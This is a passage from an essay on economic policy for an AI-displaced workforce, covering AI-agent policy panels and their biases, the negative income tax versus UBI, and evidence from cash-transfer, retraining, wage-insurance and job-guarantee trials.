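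An agent's direct opinion can differ from the choice it makes after working through the consequences, even when the goal is the same. This is a fairly serious problem for a panel that only gives opinions. But the difference doesn't prove that the later choice was better, because no real country ran these policies. The gains are simulated, and they depend on how strongly the simulated workers respond to lower taxes.

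The goal given to an AI planner matters at least as much as the method. Zheng and colleagues rewarded their planner for equality as well as productivity, and it raised the top tax rate. *Economic World Model* gave its agent GDP as the only goal, and the agent made taxes less progressive. The two simulations differ in many other ways, but a planner whose goal leaves out equality will naturally give up some of it for growth. The choice of goal determines how much each outcome counts, as the weights do in a panel's scores.

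A practical obstacle is that simulations take time and skill to build. *AgentEconomist* (2026) presents a system that turns an economic idea into a runnable experiment, such as one on how a basic income affects work and spending. Its user study compares the system with a strong general-purpose model such as GPT-5.2. The study plan calls for a record of the sources the system retrieves, each change to the hypothesis, the settings and the feedback from running the experiment. A similar record from the Google DeepMind panel would let outsiders see where a surprising score came from. (The plan has participants do the task with the general-purpose model first, so some of any improvement could simply be practice.)

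### How far to trust AI judges

One way to test a panel is to change details that shouldn't affect its scores. For example, if a negative income tax payment falls by half of whatever a person earns, the policy can accurately be described as "a payment that lets people keep half of what they earn" or "a 50 per cent tax on the poorest workers". An agent might well give the second description a lower score. Language models that act as judges also have known weaknesses, such as favouring the first option or the longer answer.

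Researchers can measure these effects by rewording the descriptions, shuffling the policies and running the panel again. If the wage subsidy drops from third place to fifteenth, its rank means little. AI judges have a clear advantage here, because human judges would remember the first wording when they read the second. Outsiders can repeat the test only if they have the instructions and access to the same version of the model, and AI companies regularly retire old versions.

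Adding more agents helps less than one might expect. Suppose each agent's prediction is typically off by 1 point, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the errors of any two agents. The typical error of the average of n agents is then

√(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ)

If the errors of ten agents are unrelated, the correlation ρ is 0 and the typical error falls to 0.32. Agents that all run on one model probably share most of their mistakes. At a correlation of 0.8, the typical error of ten agents is 0.91, and even a thousand agents lower it only to 0.89. Their scores would still look convincing because they would be nearly unanimous. Using models from several companies should help, though perhaps not by much, because those models are trained on much of the same text.

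The agents could share a political lean. *Left Leaning Models* (Chupilkin, 2025) examines how AI models evaluate economic policy, including whether they would deregulate or choose a more controlled economy. As the title indicates, the models lean left. A panel with this lean might favor redistribution and state direction of investment, both of which "Economic Policy for AGI" recommends. But the negative income tax has long had free-market supporters too, so a left-wing lean would be at most part of the explanation.

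An agent's political lean isn't always an error. How much inequality matters is a question of values, and human panels have political views too. A lean becomes a problem when it affects the scores without anyone noticing. Asking agents only to predict a policy's effects, and letting people set the weights openly, would remove some of the problem but not all of it, because political views also influence predictions, such as how many people would stop working if the state paid them.

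Another test is to compare the panel with human experts. Karger and Kuusela (2026) found that experts strongly favour targeted measures such as retraining, while the public also supports broader ones such as a job guarantee and universal basic income. The paper recommends a negative income tax, which is broader than a retraining scheme and so somewhat at odds with the experts' preference. But this comparison doesn't cleanly test the agents, because the abstract doesn't say that the recommended policies scored highest, and the authors may have used their own judgement as well.

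The experts may also have had a milder future in mind. In Karger and Kuusela's analysis, experts disagree about the economic effects mainly because they have different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. An average of their opinions therefore combines very different expectations. Giving the agents one expert's assumptions and checking whether they reach that expert's conclusions would be more informative.

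Human judgement can come from games as well as surveys. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 games in which people worked through an AI-driven economic crisis. These games are slow to run and hard to repeat exactly, but players can object that the scenario makes no sense, which an agent with a fixed scoring form may be unable to do.

The most convincing check would be to have the panel predict the results of real policy trials published after the models were trained, because a model that has already read about a trial can recall the outcome without understanding why it happened. Even accurate predictions would show the panel's skill only in an economy where most adults can still find paid work. Nobody has run a trial in a post-labour economy, so there are no results against which to check either AI judges or human experts in that scenario.

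## The negative income tax and other cash payments

Some of the earliest large social experiments tested the negative income tax (NIT) in ordinary economies. In its abstract, *Economic Policy for AGI* calls the strategy it builds on the NIT "a resilient and adaptable foundation", probably because an NIT pays out more as earnings fall, without anyone having to change the law. The abstract doesn't mention any drawbacks, but economists have argued about them for sixty years.

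### How the payment works

Milton Friedman popularised the negative income tax in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). The US income tax at the time exempted the first $600 a person earned, but people who earned less got nothing for the unused part. Friedman suggested paying them half of that unused part. A person with no income would get $300, and a person earning $400 would get $100.

The modern formula describes the same scheme from the other end. The state sets a guarantee, G, and withdraws a fraction, t, of whatever the person earns:

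payment = G − t × earnings

The payment reaches zero at earnings of G/t, where G is the payment to someone with no earnings and t is the rate at which the payment falls as earnings rise. In Friedman's example, G is $300 and t is 50 per cent, so the payment reaches zero at earnings of $600.

A more realistic guarantee today might be $12,000 a year, again with t at 50 per cent. For someone earning $10,000, the payment falls by $5,000 to $7,000, making their total income $17,000. The payment stops once earnings reach $24,000. Someone who loses all their earnings receives the full $12,000.

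Choosing t is difficult. At 50 per cent, a worker who earns an extra dollar keeps only 50 cents, or about 42 cents after American payroll tax. Cutting t to 25 per cent lets workers keep more of what they earn, but then the payment continues up to earnings of $48,000, and millions more people qualify. The government could keep the limit at $24,000 by also halving the guarantee, but few people could live on $6,000 a year.

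### How it compares with a basic income

Universal basic income (UBI) pays everyone the same amount. Trammell and Ho list Elon Musk, the investor Vinod Khosla and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton among its prominent supporters. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said a UBI could be necessary if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, according to Hogg (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income*.

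A universal basic income (UBI) can have the same net effect as a negative income tax (NIT), depending on the tax that funds it, even though only the NIT payment depends on income. For example, giving everyone $12,000 and taxing their first $24,000 of earnings at 50 per cent has the same net effect as an NIT that pays $12,000 to people with no earnings and shrinks by 50 cents for each dollar earned until it reaches zero.

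| Earnings | NIT payment | UBI | Tax | UBI minus tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 | $12,000 |
| $10,000 | $7,000 | $12,000 | $5,000 | $7,000 |
| $24,000 | $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
| $40,000 | $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
| $60,000 | $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
| **Total** | **$19,000** | **$60,000** | **$41,000** | **$19,000** |

Under either system, each of the five people ends up with the same amount of money and keeps the same share of each extra dollar they earn. The government also has to raise the same $19,000 from other taxes.

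The most visible difference is the gross budget. The UBI pays out $60,000 and takes back $41,000 in tax. The United States has roughly 265 million adults, so $12,000 each would come to about $3.2 trillion a year, well over half of current federal revenue. Much of that money would return to the people who paid it in taxes, but voters would still see a very large tax rise.

Timing also differs. A UBI arrives every month whatever a person earns, and the tax office settles any tax owed later. An NIT office has to know what people earn before it can pay them the right amount, so recipients have to report their income, and some will report it late, wrongly or not at all. Others who qualify never apply. Congress created the Earned Income Tax Credit for low earners in 1975, and roughly a fifth of Americans who qualify for it don't claim it. Stigma may add to the problem, since claiming an NIT marks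 a person as poor, while everyone gets a UBI.

Finally, a UBI goes to individuals, but an NIT is usually based on household income. A translator who loses all her work might get nothing from a household NIT because her husband earns $50,000. This saves the government money but leaves her financially dependent on him.

### From a mild shock to a post-labour economy

An NIT is an automatic stabiliser because spending on it rises when earnings fall. Here is what happens to the five people above if AI reduces all their earnings by the same proportion.

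| Fall in earnings | Total earnings | People receiving the NIT | Total NIT spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $134,000 | 2 | $19,000 |
| 50% | $67,000 | 4 | $29,500 |
| 90% | $13,400 | 5 | $53,300 |
| 100% | $0 | 5 | $60,000 |

In the last row, the NIT has become a UBI. Everyone receives the full guarantee, so the gross budget is no longer smaller than a UBI's. A government that starts with an NIT therefore doesn't need to predict how far displacement will go. But it still has to fund the payments, and in the last row spending has tripled while there are no wages left to tax.

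The NIT works reasonably well as modest support in a mild shock. A cashier on $2,000 a month who spends six weeks between supermarket jobs would get about $1,400 if the office assessed income monthly. The scheme is weaker in a moderate shock. A translator whose pay falls from $60,000 to $30,000 a year gets nothing, because she still earns more than the $24,000 cutoff. If she then loses all her work, she gets $12,000 a year, a fifth of her original pay.

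An income-tested payment helps only people who are poor or become poor. This limit matters if AI lowers wages before it eliminates jobs, as Imas and colleagues expect. Covering the translator's first loss would require a higher guarantee, a lower withdrawal rate or a separate policy such as wage insurance, which compensates people who have to take a lower-paid job. Hogg reports that Amodei also proposes wage insurance.

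The formula above counts only earnings, so a shareholder living on $500,000 a year in dividends would receive the full guarantee. In a nearly post-labour economy, with few wages left, the income test would screen out almost nobody unless the state also counted capital income.

The guarantee also has to grow. If the economy expands by 15 per cent a year, as in the extreme scenario described by Korinek and colleagues, output doubles in about five years. A guarantee fixed at $12,000 would then be half as large a share of the average income, even if it could still buy as much. Growiec and colleagues favour a UBI funded by capital taxes and tied to capital income. If one person has $100,000 of capital income and another has none, a 30 per cent tax, shared equally, gives each of them $15,000, so they end up with $85,000 and $15,000. If capital income doubles, the payment doubles too, without a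 vote in parliament, and the tax still closes 30 per cent of the gap between them. But the payment would also shrink in a stock-market slump, when some recipients might have nothing else to live on.

### The American experiments of 1968 to 1982

The US government funded four randomised trials of a negative income tax (NIT) in New Jersey and Pennsylvania; rural Iowa and North Carolina; Gary, Indiana; and Seattle and Denver. Politicians were also considering the policy at the time. In 1969 President Nixon proposed a limited NIT for families with children, which passed the House of Representatives but failed in the Senate.

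The Seattle and Denver trial was the largest, with about 4,800 families. Researchers randomly assigned some to one of several NIT plans and others to a control group. For a family of four, the guarantee ranged from $3,800 to $5,600 in 1971 prices, which was from just under the official poverty line to about a third above it. The withdrawal rate began at 50, 70 or 80 per cent, depending on the plan. Most families knew the payments would last three or five years. Some also received career counselling or subsidised training, which made the results harder to interpret.

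SRI International, the research institute that evaluated the trial, estimated in its 1983 final report that husbands reduced their hours by about 9 per cent and wives by about 20 per cent. Much of the reduction came from longer spells without a job rather than shorter working weeks. The percentage for wives is large partly because many of them worked few hours to begin with. Philip Robins pooled the four experiments in a 1985 comparison and found that husbands worked the equivalent of about two full-time weeks less per year, wives and single mothers about three, and young people about four.

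The true effect may have been smaller or larger than this. Families on an NIT could get larger payments by hiding earnings, while control families had no such incentive, so some of the measured drop in work may have been underreporting. Researchers who checked the Gary results against official earnings records found signs of this. But in Seattle and Denver, families with five years of payments cut their hours more than families with three. A worker might keep a good job if the payments were temporary but give it up if they were permanent.

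The most damaging result at the time concerned marriage, not work. Michael Hannan, Nancy Tuma and Lyle Groeneveld reported that black and white couples on an NIT broke up substantially more often than couples in the control group. One explanation was that the payment allowed wives to leave unhappy marriages. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who had helped develop Nixon's plan, publicly turned against a guaranteed income after seeing the results.

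However, the reported rise in break-ups was largest under the least generous plans, although a bigger guarantee should have made it easier to leave. In 1990, Glen Cain and Douglas Wissoker reanalysed the data, separating the effect of the NIT from that of the training programmes and concentrating on couples with children. They found no significant effect on break-ups. Hannan and Tuma defended the original result, and the two sides never agreed. The safest conclusion is that the trial gives no reliable estimate of how an NIT affects marriages. The question still matters for design, because a scheme that assesses households can pay a couple more if they live apart. Individual payments avoid this problem.

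### A thousand dollars a month in Texas and Illinois

The best recent evidence comes from *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, a working paper by Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues that first appeared in 2024. From late 2020, 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month for three years with no conditions, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40 when they enrolled. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, helped fund the trial, so AI companies have an interest in both this evidence and Google DeepMind's paper.

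The estimated fall in employment was 2 percentage points in the first version of the working paper and is close to 4 in a revised version. Recipients worked one to two hours less per week, and their partners cut back by a similar amount. Recipients' annual income, excluding the payments, was about $2,000 lower than the control group's. They received $11,400 a year more in payments than the control group, so the lower income offset about 18 cents of each extra dollar.

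Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in the quality of recipients' jobs and no significant increase in education overall, although younger recipients may have studied a little more. The largest share of the freed time went to leisure. Supporters of guaranteed income had hoped people would use the money to find better jobs or retrain. The results are disappointing if the payments are meant to help people move into new occupations, but much less so if they are only meant to help households pay the rent.

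The trial can't directly measure the effect of an NIT, even one with the same $12,000 guarantee. A cash payment makes people richer, so they can afford to work less. If the payment shrinks as they earn more, they also gain less from each extra hour of work. The Texas and Illinois payments did not shrink, so Vivalt and colleagues measured only the effect of being richer. Under an NIT, a participant earning $16,000 would receive $4,000 instead of $12,000, which gives her less reason to cut back, but she would also keep only half of any raise. An NIT could therefore reduce work by more or less than the trial's payments.

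### Why the results may not carry over

All of these trials compared people who received payments with people who did not, in economies where most people who wanted a job could find one. If 4 in every 100 recipients stop working and employers can't replace them, the economy loses 4 workers. But if a hundred people are applying for thirty jobs, someone else takes each job that a recipient gives up. Employment doesn't fall, and the people who most wanted to stop working have stopped. A trial that followed only the recipients would still record a loss of 4 jobs.

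(Seattle is a partial exception. Boeing was laying off much of its workforce when the trial began, and local unemployment rose above 10 per cent. But there was still work in other parts of the country.)

How much the work disincentive matters also depends on what AI makes scarce. Under partial automation, a nurse who cuts her hours could do more harm to the economy than she would today, because a shortage of work like hers would hold back everything else. If machines can do everything, her missing hours matter very little. The work disincentive is therefore most worrying under partial automation and least worrying under full automation, while the NIT becomes steadily more expensive as automation advances. A government could start with a low withdrawal rate to keep people in the jobs that still need them.

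Small trials also miss effects that appear only when a whole community is eligible. A thousand people spread over two states can't change local wages or make it normal not to have a job. In a 1970s experiment, the Canadian province of Manitoba made everyone in the town of Dauphin eligible for a guaranteed income. In a 2017 analysis, David Calnitsky and Jonathan Latner found that labour-market participation fell by about 11 percentage points, and they attributed roughly 30 per cent of the fall to the influence of other people in the town. The result comes from only one town, but it suggests that a national scheme could reduce work by more than the American trials imply.

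No one in these trials paid higher taxes to fund the payments, either. A national NIT would make some people poorer, and they might work more to make up the loss, or less because the tax takes more of each dollar they earn.

### Paying people in time

An NIT that runs through annual tax returns could easily fail to give people money soon after they lose their jobs. Suppose a worker on $60,000 a year loses her job at the end of June. She has already earned $30,000, which is above the $24,000 limit, so she gets nothing for the year even though she has no income for half of it.

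Assessing income monthly solves this. The guarantee becomes $1,000 a month, and she receives $6,000 between July and December. But monthly assessment is unfair in a different way. A person who earns $24,000 in six busy months and nothing in the other six also gets $6,000, while someone who earns the same amount evenly over the year gets no payment.

Monthly assessment is practical. Families in the Seattle and Denver trial reported their income every month. Britain's Universal Credit, a household benefit that resembles an NIT but has work requirements, uses the pay data that employers send to the tax office. The benefit falls by 55 pence for each extra pound of take-home pay. Even so, new claimants usually wait about five weeks for their first payment. Freelancers such as the translator have to report their own earnings because they have no employer to do it.

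Errors in assessing income can do serious harm. Australia's Robodebt scheme divided people's annual income evenly across fortnights and compared the result with the benefits they had claimed for each one, so anyone with irregular work could appear to have cheated. The government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people before conceding that the method was unlawful.

A UBI avoids most of these problems because people are already receiving it when they lose their jobs. Keeping unemployment insurance alongside an NIT would also help, since unemployment benefits depend on previous wages and can cover the first few months.

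### Depending on the state

Jacobs and Imas cover "Welfare and agency" under one heading in their essay, and cash payments illustrate why the two belong together. A guaranteed income lets people refuse a bad job or leave a bad marriage. *Welfare for the 21st Century* (2026), written by researchers who have evaluated guaranteed-income trials, treats this autonomy as central. It proposes judging a UBI first by its direct effect on recipients' welfare, and in comparison with existing welfare policies. That comparison often favours cash with few conditions, because many existing benefits come with appointments, job-search rules and penalties.

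The drawback is that the government could cut the payment or attach conditions to it when recipients have no other income. Trammell and Ho describe this as a fragile equilibrium that requires firms to stay answerable to the state and the state to keep supporting its citizens.

Besides pointing to the transfers that elderly people already receive, they reply that rich people pay taxes because other taxpayers fund a legal system that punishes anyone who doesn't. This could continue when most people no longer work. Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, also thinks the problem is familiar. Most Americans, including children, pensioners and full-time carers, have no job, and welfare programmes already support many of them. Bruenig thinks the solutions already exist, and that "productive technologies make them easier to implement, not harder".

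This is reassuring about whether governments could administer the payments, but less so about whether the payments would keep political support. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and their working children expect to draw a pension one day. If most adults depended on the payments and a small group of owners paid for them, it is less clear who would defend them. The recipients would be a majority of voters, so the outcome would depend on whether votes still controlled the government.

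An NIT may be more politically vulnerable than a UBI in the early years. Only two of the five people in the example above receive it at first, and the other three could see it as a payment to somebody else. Under a UBI, all five get a monthly payment, even though three of them gain nothing on balance.

Recipients could protect themselves by saving part of the payment and buying shares, as Trammell and Ho point out, but someone living on $12,000 a year has little to save. Trammell and Ho also note that the state might stop people from borrowing against future payments, so that nobody could sign away a lifetime of income. Cash payments do little to spread ownership. In Wossnig's simulation, an income tax that funds a UBI leaves wealth inequality close to where it would be with no policy. This is the main argument for universal basic capital, which gives people assets as well as, or instead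 of, cash.

### What it would cost

The cost of a guarantee depends heavily on what it replaces. *UBI needs AGI to make sense*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, lists the programmes in America's already extensive welfare state, including Social Security, Medicare, food assistance and housing support. Adding an NIT to them would be expensive, and replacing them would hurt some of the people who need help most. Supplemental Security Income, for example, pays a disabled adult with no other income up to $994 a month in 2026, or $11,928 a year. Swapping it for a $12,000 guarantee would leave someone receiving the maximum $72 a year better off, but losing Medicaid, the health cover that usually comes with the benefit, could cost them many times more.

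Friedman wanted the NIT to replace existing welfare programmes, which is one reason it has appealed to people who otherwise dislike welfare spending. Supporters on the left have more often wanted to add it to them. Supporters of an NIT can therefore disagree about whether total spending should go up or down. The abstract of *Economic Policy for AGI* doesn't say which existing benefits, if any, the NIT would replace.

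Borrowing is a poor way to cover the difference for long. In Wossnig's simulation, states that tax enough stay solvent, but those that promise a universal income on too small a tax base eventually lose control of their debt because the interest rate is higher than the growth rate. If debt equals a year's output, interest is 6 per cent and growth is 3 per cent, debt relative to output rises by about 3 per cent a year even if taxes cover all spending except interest.

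In the proposals that Hogg reports, Amodei answers that fast growth should create the tax base. It should, but much of the new income may be in places where today's taxes collect little. Korinek and Lockwood (2025), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, warn that AI could gradually erode the labour-income tax base. In the earlier example, AI doubles output to 200 while total pay stays at 60. Cash payments worth 40 would then require a 67 per cent tax on wages alone, or a 20 per cent tax on all income.

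## Policies that support work, and industrial policy

A negative income tax costs less when more people have jobs. With the $12,000 guarantee and 50 per cent withdrawal rate from the earlier example, someone who goes from no earnings to a $24,000 job saves the state the whole $12,000, plus whatever tax they start to pay. This gives the government a financial reason to keep people in work, apart from any benefit they get from working.

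Neither the abstract of *Economic Policy for AGI* nor the summary of the essay by Jacobs and Imas lists or rates the labour policies, though according to one of the essay's headings, some interventions are more feasible than others. The obvious candidates are retraining, unemployment insurance, wage insurance, wage subsidies, shorter hours and job guarantees. Most of these depend on labour market conditions that AI could remove, such as vacancies in another occupation.

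### Retraining

Retraining moves people from tasks that AI can do to tasks it can't. But *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) notes that wages hold up only if the economy also creates new tasks for people. Retraining helps people move into those new tasks sooner, but it doesn't create them.

Ordinary retraining has a mediocre record. A large randomised trial of the main US government training programmes for adults and laid-off workers found that access to training money did little for earnings over the first 30 months. Sector-based training has done much better. Its organisers pick an occupation with vacancies, design the course with employers, screen applicants for aptitude and help them find a job afterwards. In the WorkAdvance trial, which began in 2011, researchers randomly assigned about 2,600 low-income adults in New York, Oklahoma and Ohio to either sector-based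 programmes or a control group. In the second year, those offered training earned about 14 per cent more. Lawrence Katz and colleagues compared several such trials in 2022 and found earnings gains ranging from just over a tenth to more than a third. Participants gained largely by moving into better-paid occupations and industries, not just by being more likely to have a job.

These results may not apply to workers who lose their jobs to AI. The programmes turned away many applicants, so their results are weak evidence of what training would do for everyone. Per Scholas, the WorkAdvance provider with the strongest results, trained people for entry-level computer support, which is work that AI might now displace.

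Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US programme for people who lose their jobs because of foreign trade, provides more direct evidence on laid-off workers. In a 2018 study, Benjamin Hyman compared applicants who happened to be assigned to lenient investigators with those assigned to strict ones. Workers who got into the programme, which combined training with extended benefits, earned about $50,000 more over ten years. But the annual advantage had disappeared by the end of the decade, and skills could lose their value faster if AI keeps improving. A course that costs $20,000 in fees and lost pay, and raises earnings by $5,000 a year, takes four years to pay for itself. If AI takes over the new occupation after three years, the student will not have recovered the cost.

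*Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?* (2026) simulates subsidised training in AI-related skills for low-income workers in China. The subsidy narrowed the simulated wage gap, but its overall effect was limited, and the authors don't regard it as a solution to inequality on its own.

Paying employers to train people might reduce the risk of choosing the wrong occupation, since a firm that takes on a trainee presumably expects to need one. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), a collection of outside proposals that the company does not necessarily endorse, includes a plan by Abigail Ball and Oren Cass to give US employers $10,000 a year for creating formal trainee positions. It also includes a tax reform proposed by Revana Sharfuddin, who points out that American firms can deduct the cost of an AI system immediately but face restrictions on deducting the cost of training workers.

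Retraining works well for frictional job losses and for the loss of a single occupation. It fails once displaced workers outnumber the vacancies they could train for. If 1,000 former translators qualify as electricians but there are only 200 vacancies, most will have trained for jobs they can't get.

### Unemployment insurance and wage insurance

A government can expand unemployment insurance by paying more, paying for longer or covering more people, such as freelancers. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind research review, cites evidence that unemployment harms health less and raises suicide risk less in US states with more generous benefits. Generous benefits also lead some people to search longer for work, which is the usual objection to them. That matters less when jobs are scarce, but benefits are then likely to run out before people find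 work. *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* (Monroe, 2026) argues that widespread job displacement would require other policies.

Wage insurance pays out only once people are back at work. Suppose the translator loses a $60,000 job and could get another at $30,000. Insurance that covers half the difference would add $15,000 a year, making her more likely to take the new job. The American version pays for up to two years but caps the total at $10,000, so she would reach the limit in eight months.

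The best study of the policy is Hyman, Kovak and Leive's *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024). Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, laid-off workers aged 50 or over could choose wage insurance, while younger ones could get only training and extended unemployment benefits. Workers just above and just below 50 are otherwise very similar, so a jump in employment at that age is good evidence that the insurance caused it. Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which reduces employment. Hyman and colleagues estimated that effect using workers whose employers had applied to the programme unsuccessfully, then removed it from their estimate of the insurance's effect.

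The study covered 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms. Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points in the first two years, but the effect faded to zero after four years. Over those four years, eligible workers earned over $18,000 more, not counting the subsidy, than those who narrowly missed out, who earned an average of $68,630 in total. Almost all of the gain came from going back to work sooner. There was little sign that people settled for worse jobs, or that the insurance helped them move into growing industries, which its supporters had hoped it would do.

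The programme paid for itself, because the extra tax revenue and the savings on unemployment benefits exceeded the cost of the insurance. However, in *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories*, an earlier study of workers in Virginia, Hyman, Kovak and colleagues (2021) found that retraining may eventually have effects on employment and earnings similar to those of wage insurance.

Minor eligibility rules can make wage insurance fail. A Canadian trial covered 75 per cent of lost wages, more than the American programme did, but required people to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and few managed it. In the American study, over 40 per cent of the eligible workers who found a job took longer than 26 weeks. Germany required people to apply before they started the new job, and participation stayed low.

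Expanding wage insurance raises a more serious concern. When jobs are scarce, it can change who gets them without changing how many people work. Hyman and colleagues note that their cost-benefit estimate leaves out such effects, which would matter if the programme covered far more workers. Their similar results in places with high and low unemployment are encouraging, but none of those places had lost a fifth of its office jobs to AI.

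Wage insurance is also a temporary response to lasting structural displacement. It pays only people who lose their jobs, so it would not cover the early pay cuts that Imas expects. Extending it to people who stay in the same job would invite fraud, because an employer and a worker could agree on a low official wage and share the subsidy.

Some economists want to adapt these programmes to AI. In *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, Robert Litan, who co-wrote a wage insurance proposal in 1986, sets out the design and cost of a plan to protect workers from AI disruption. In Anthropic's collection, Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning suggest starting an Automation Adjustment Assistance programme at about $700 million a year. That would be almost $12,000 per person at the average pace of AI-attributed layoffs since May 2023, roughly 60,000 a year, but only $70 per person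 if ten million workers were displaced. They therefore want the budget to rise and fall automatically with displacement.

### Wage subsidies and shorter hours

A wage subsidy makes workers cheaper to employ or low-paid jobs more attractive. Suppose a worker won't accept less than $15 an hour, and AI can do the same work for $12. A $3 subsidy saves the job. If the AI's price falls to $6, the subsidy has to rise to $9, and if it falls to $1, the state has to pay $14 of the $15. As AI gets cheaper, the subsidy gradually becomes a basic income that people have to turn up to work to receive.

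The true cost per job is higher than this, because subsidies also go to workers who were never at risk. If a firm with 100 workers would have cut ten of them, and the state pays $3 an hour for all 100, each job saved costs the state $30 an hour. Subsidising only new hires avoids much of this waste, but it gives firms a reason to replace existing workers with subsidised ones.

Canada's Self-Sufficiency Project, a randomised trial in the 1990s, paid the subsidy to workers instead of employers. Single parents on long-term welfare who found full-time work within a year received half the gap between their earnings and a fixed benchmark. Hyman and colleagues report that the project raised employment and earnings by about as much as American wage insurance and also paid for itself. But most of the effect on work faded after the payments ended, a drawback for a policy meant to counter a lasting fall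 in demand.

Shorter hours spread the remaining work among more people. If ten translators each work 40 hours a week and AI cuts the demand for their time from 400 hours to 320, the agency can lay off two of them or put all ten on 32 hours. At $30 an hour, the shorter week cuts each translator's pay from $1,200 to $960. Raising the rate to $37.50 would restore their pay, but it would also give the agency a stronger reason to use AI for the remaining work.

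Germany's short-time work scheme, Kurzarbeit, avoids this because the state replaces at least 60 per cent of the take-home pay that people lose. In 2009 the German economy shrank by about 5 per cent, yet unemployment barely rose, partly because well over a million people were on reduced hours at the peak. But German firms expected their customers to come back. If demand for translators kept falling, the state would be paying people to stay in an occupation they ought to leave. Once the ten translators were sharing 40 hours of work a week, each would be earning $120.

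A national cut in working hours would also affect occupations that are short of workers. A hospital couldn't replace a nurse's lost hours with a translator's. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* argues that because AI's effects will be uneven, policy should be targeted and adaptive instead of sweeping. A shorter week for everyone seems clearly to be a sweeping intervention.

### Job guarantees

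Under a job guarantee, the state offers work to anyone who can't find it. The best evidence comes from Gramatneusiedl, an Austrian municipality that includes the former factory village of Marienthal. In the early 1930s, after the local textile mill closed, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied the unemployed there. They found that people did less with their free time once they had more of it, and borrowed fewer library books.

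In October 2020 the regional employment service began offering a job to every long-term unemployed person in the municipality. Kasy and Lehner describe the scheme as voluntary, with no penalty for refusing. Participants prepared for up to eight weeks, then took either a subsidised job with an ordinary employer or one in a new social enterprise that did childcare, gardening, renovation and carpentry. Some created their own projects.

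Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, evaluated the scheme in three ways. They paired similar participants and randomly chose which of the two would start first. They compared the municipality with a synthetic control, a weighted combination of similar towns. And they compared participants with similar unemployed people in other towns, which also let them see whether people felt better once they knew a job was coming.

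The scheme improved participants' economic and social wellbeing, but not their physical health. Long-term unemployment in the municipality fell sharply, and Kasy and Lehner found no sign that other residents lost work as a result. In their 2022 version of the study, total unemployment fell by slightly less than long-term unemployment. People due to join the scheme reported higher wellbeing, status and social inclusion even before they started.

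These results are good, but the randomised comparison included only about sixty people and ended when the second group started a few months later. Lehner (2023) puts the cost at €29,841 per participant per year. At that price, a million guaranteed jobs would cost about €30 billion a year, although the state would get some of it back through taxes and lower benefit payments. A national scheme would also need useful work for a million people, including former translators and accountants who may not want jobs such as gardening.

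If a guaranteed job pays $15 an hour, private employers can't easily hire anyone for less, and some will buy more AI instead. Setting the pay low avoids this but makes the guarantee less useful as a source of income.

The Gulf states have run something close to a job guarantee for decades. In 2001, most of them employed over 60 per cent of their working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90 per cent. Chan and colleagues report that public employees in Arab countries are happier than private-sector employees, probably because of good pay, light workloads and job security. But many young citizens turned down private jobs while they waited for a government one. After the oil price crashed in 2014, governments found it hard to move people into private work. Some cut subsidies, and when people protested, the authorities often became more repressive.

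A job guarantee can remain viable further along the spectrum than any other policy here because it doesn't depend on private employers wanting human workers. It does need funding and worthwhile work. In a nearly post-labour economy, AI could do gardening and carpentry better and more cheaply, so the state would provide the jobs for the workers' benefit.

### What work provides besides pay

In a recent US poll, 67 per cent of respondents said people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. Chan and colleagues test this belief by reviewing research on groups that don't work or don't need to, including the unemployed, retirees, lottery winners and stay-at-home mothers.

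Unemployment does more damage than the lost income can explain. Studies of mass layoffs and factory closures show that it harms mental health and life satisfaction. Even in Denmark, which has a generous welfare state, mortality among people who lost their jobs was 79 per cent higher in the year of the closure and still 11 per cent higher twenty years later. The unemployed feel about as good from day to day as people with jobs, because a lot of work is unpleasant and they have more time for leisure, but they are much less satisfied with their lives as a whole.

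Jahoda thought work provides five things besides money: a structure for the day, contact with others, status, regular activity and a shared purpose. The psychologist David Fryer replied that unemployment hurts mainly because poverty leaves people unable to plan or control their lives. An Australian study comparing the two theories found some truth in both. Financial strain was the best predictor of wellbeing. Status, time structure and shared purpose also mattered, but social contact and regular activity did not.

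Retirees have no job either, yet over 90 per cent of American retirees say they are satisfied with their lives. In one study that followed people through retirement, about 70 per cent saw little change in wellbeing, 25 per cent had a dip and then recovered, and 5 per cent steadily improved. The sample included only people who lived for at least eight years or so after retiring, which may make the results look better than they would for all retirees. The 20 to 30 per cent who feel that someone or something forced them to retire do much worse, and their wellbeing is closer to that of the unemployed. Mothers' wellbeing also depends less on whether they have a job than on whether they want one.

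Social expectations seem to explain part of the difference. When unemployed Germans retire, they are no longer expected to work, and they become more satisfied with their lives even though their income and daily routine hardly change.

Most people who can afford to stop working don't. In American and Swedish studies, 85 to 89 per cent of lottery winners kept working, and the average prize in one American study was $7.2 million. Many Swedish winners used the money to work more flexibly, for example by taking a few weeks of unpaid leave or reducing their hours. This suggests that people might much prefer shorter hours to not working at all, at least while their friends still have jobs.

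Chan and colleagues conclude that a basic income on its own would be far from enough, because it replaces the pay from work but not the status or purpose, and can leave people dependent on whoever provides it. I put more weight than they do on their evidence about pensioners, who live largely on regular payments and are mostly fine. The paper also leaves out studies of basic income because most participants still work.

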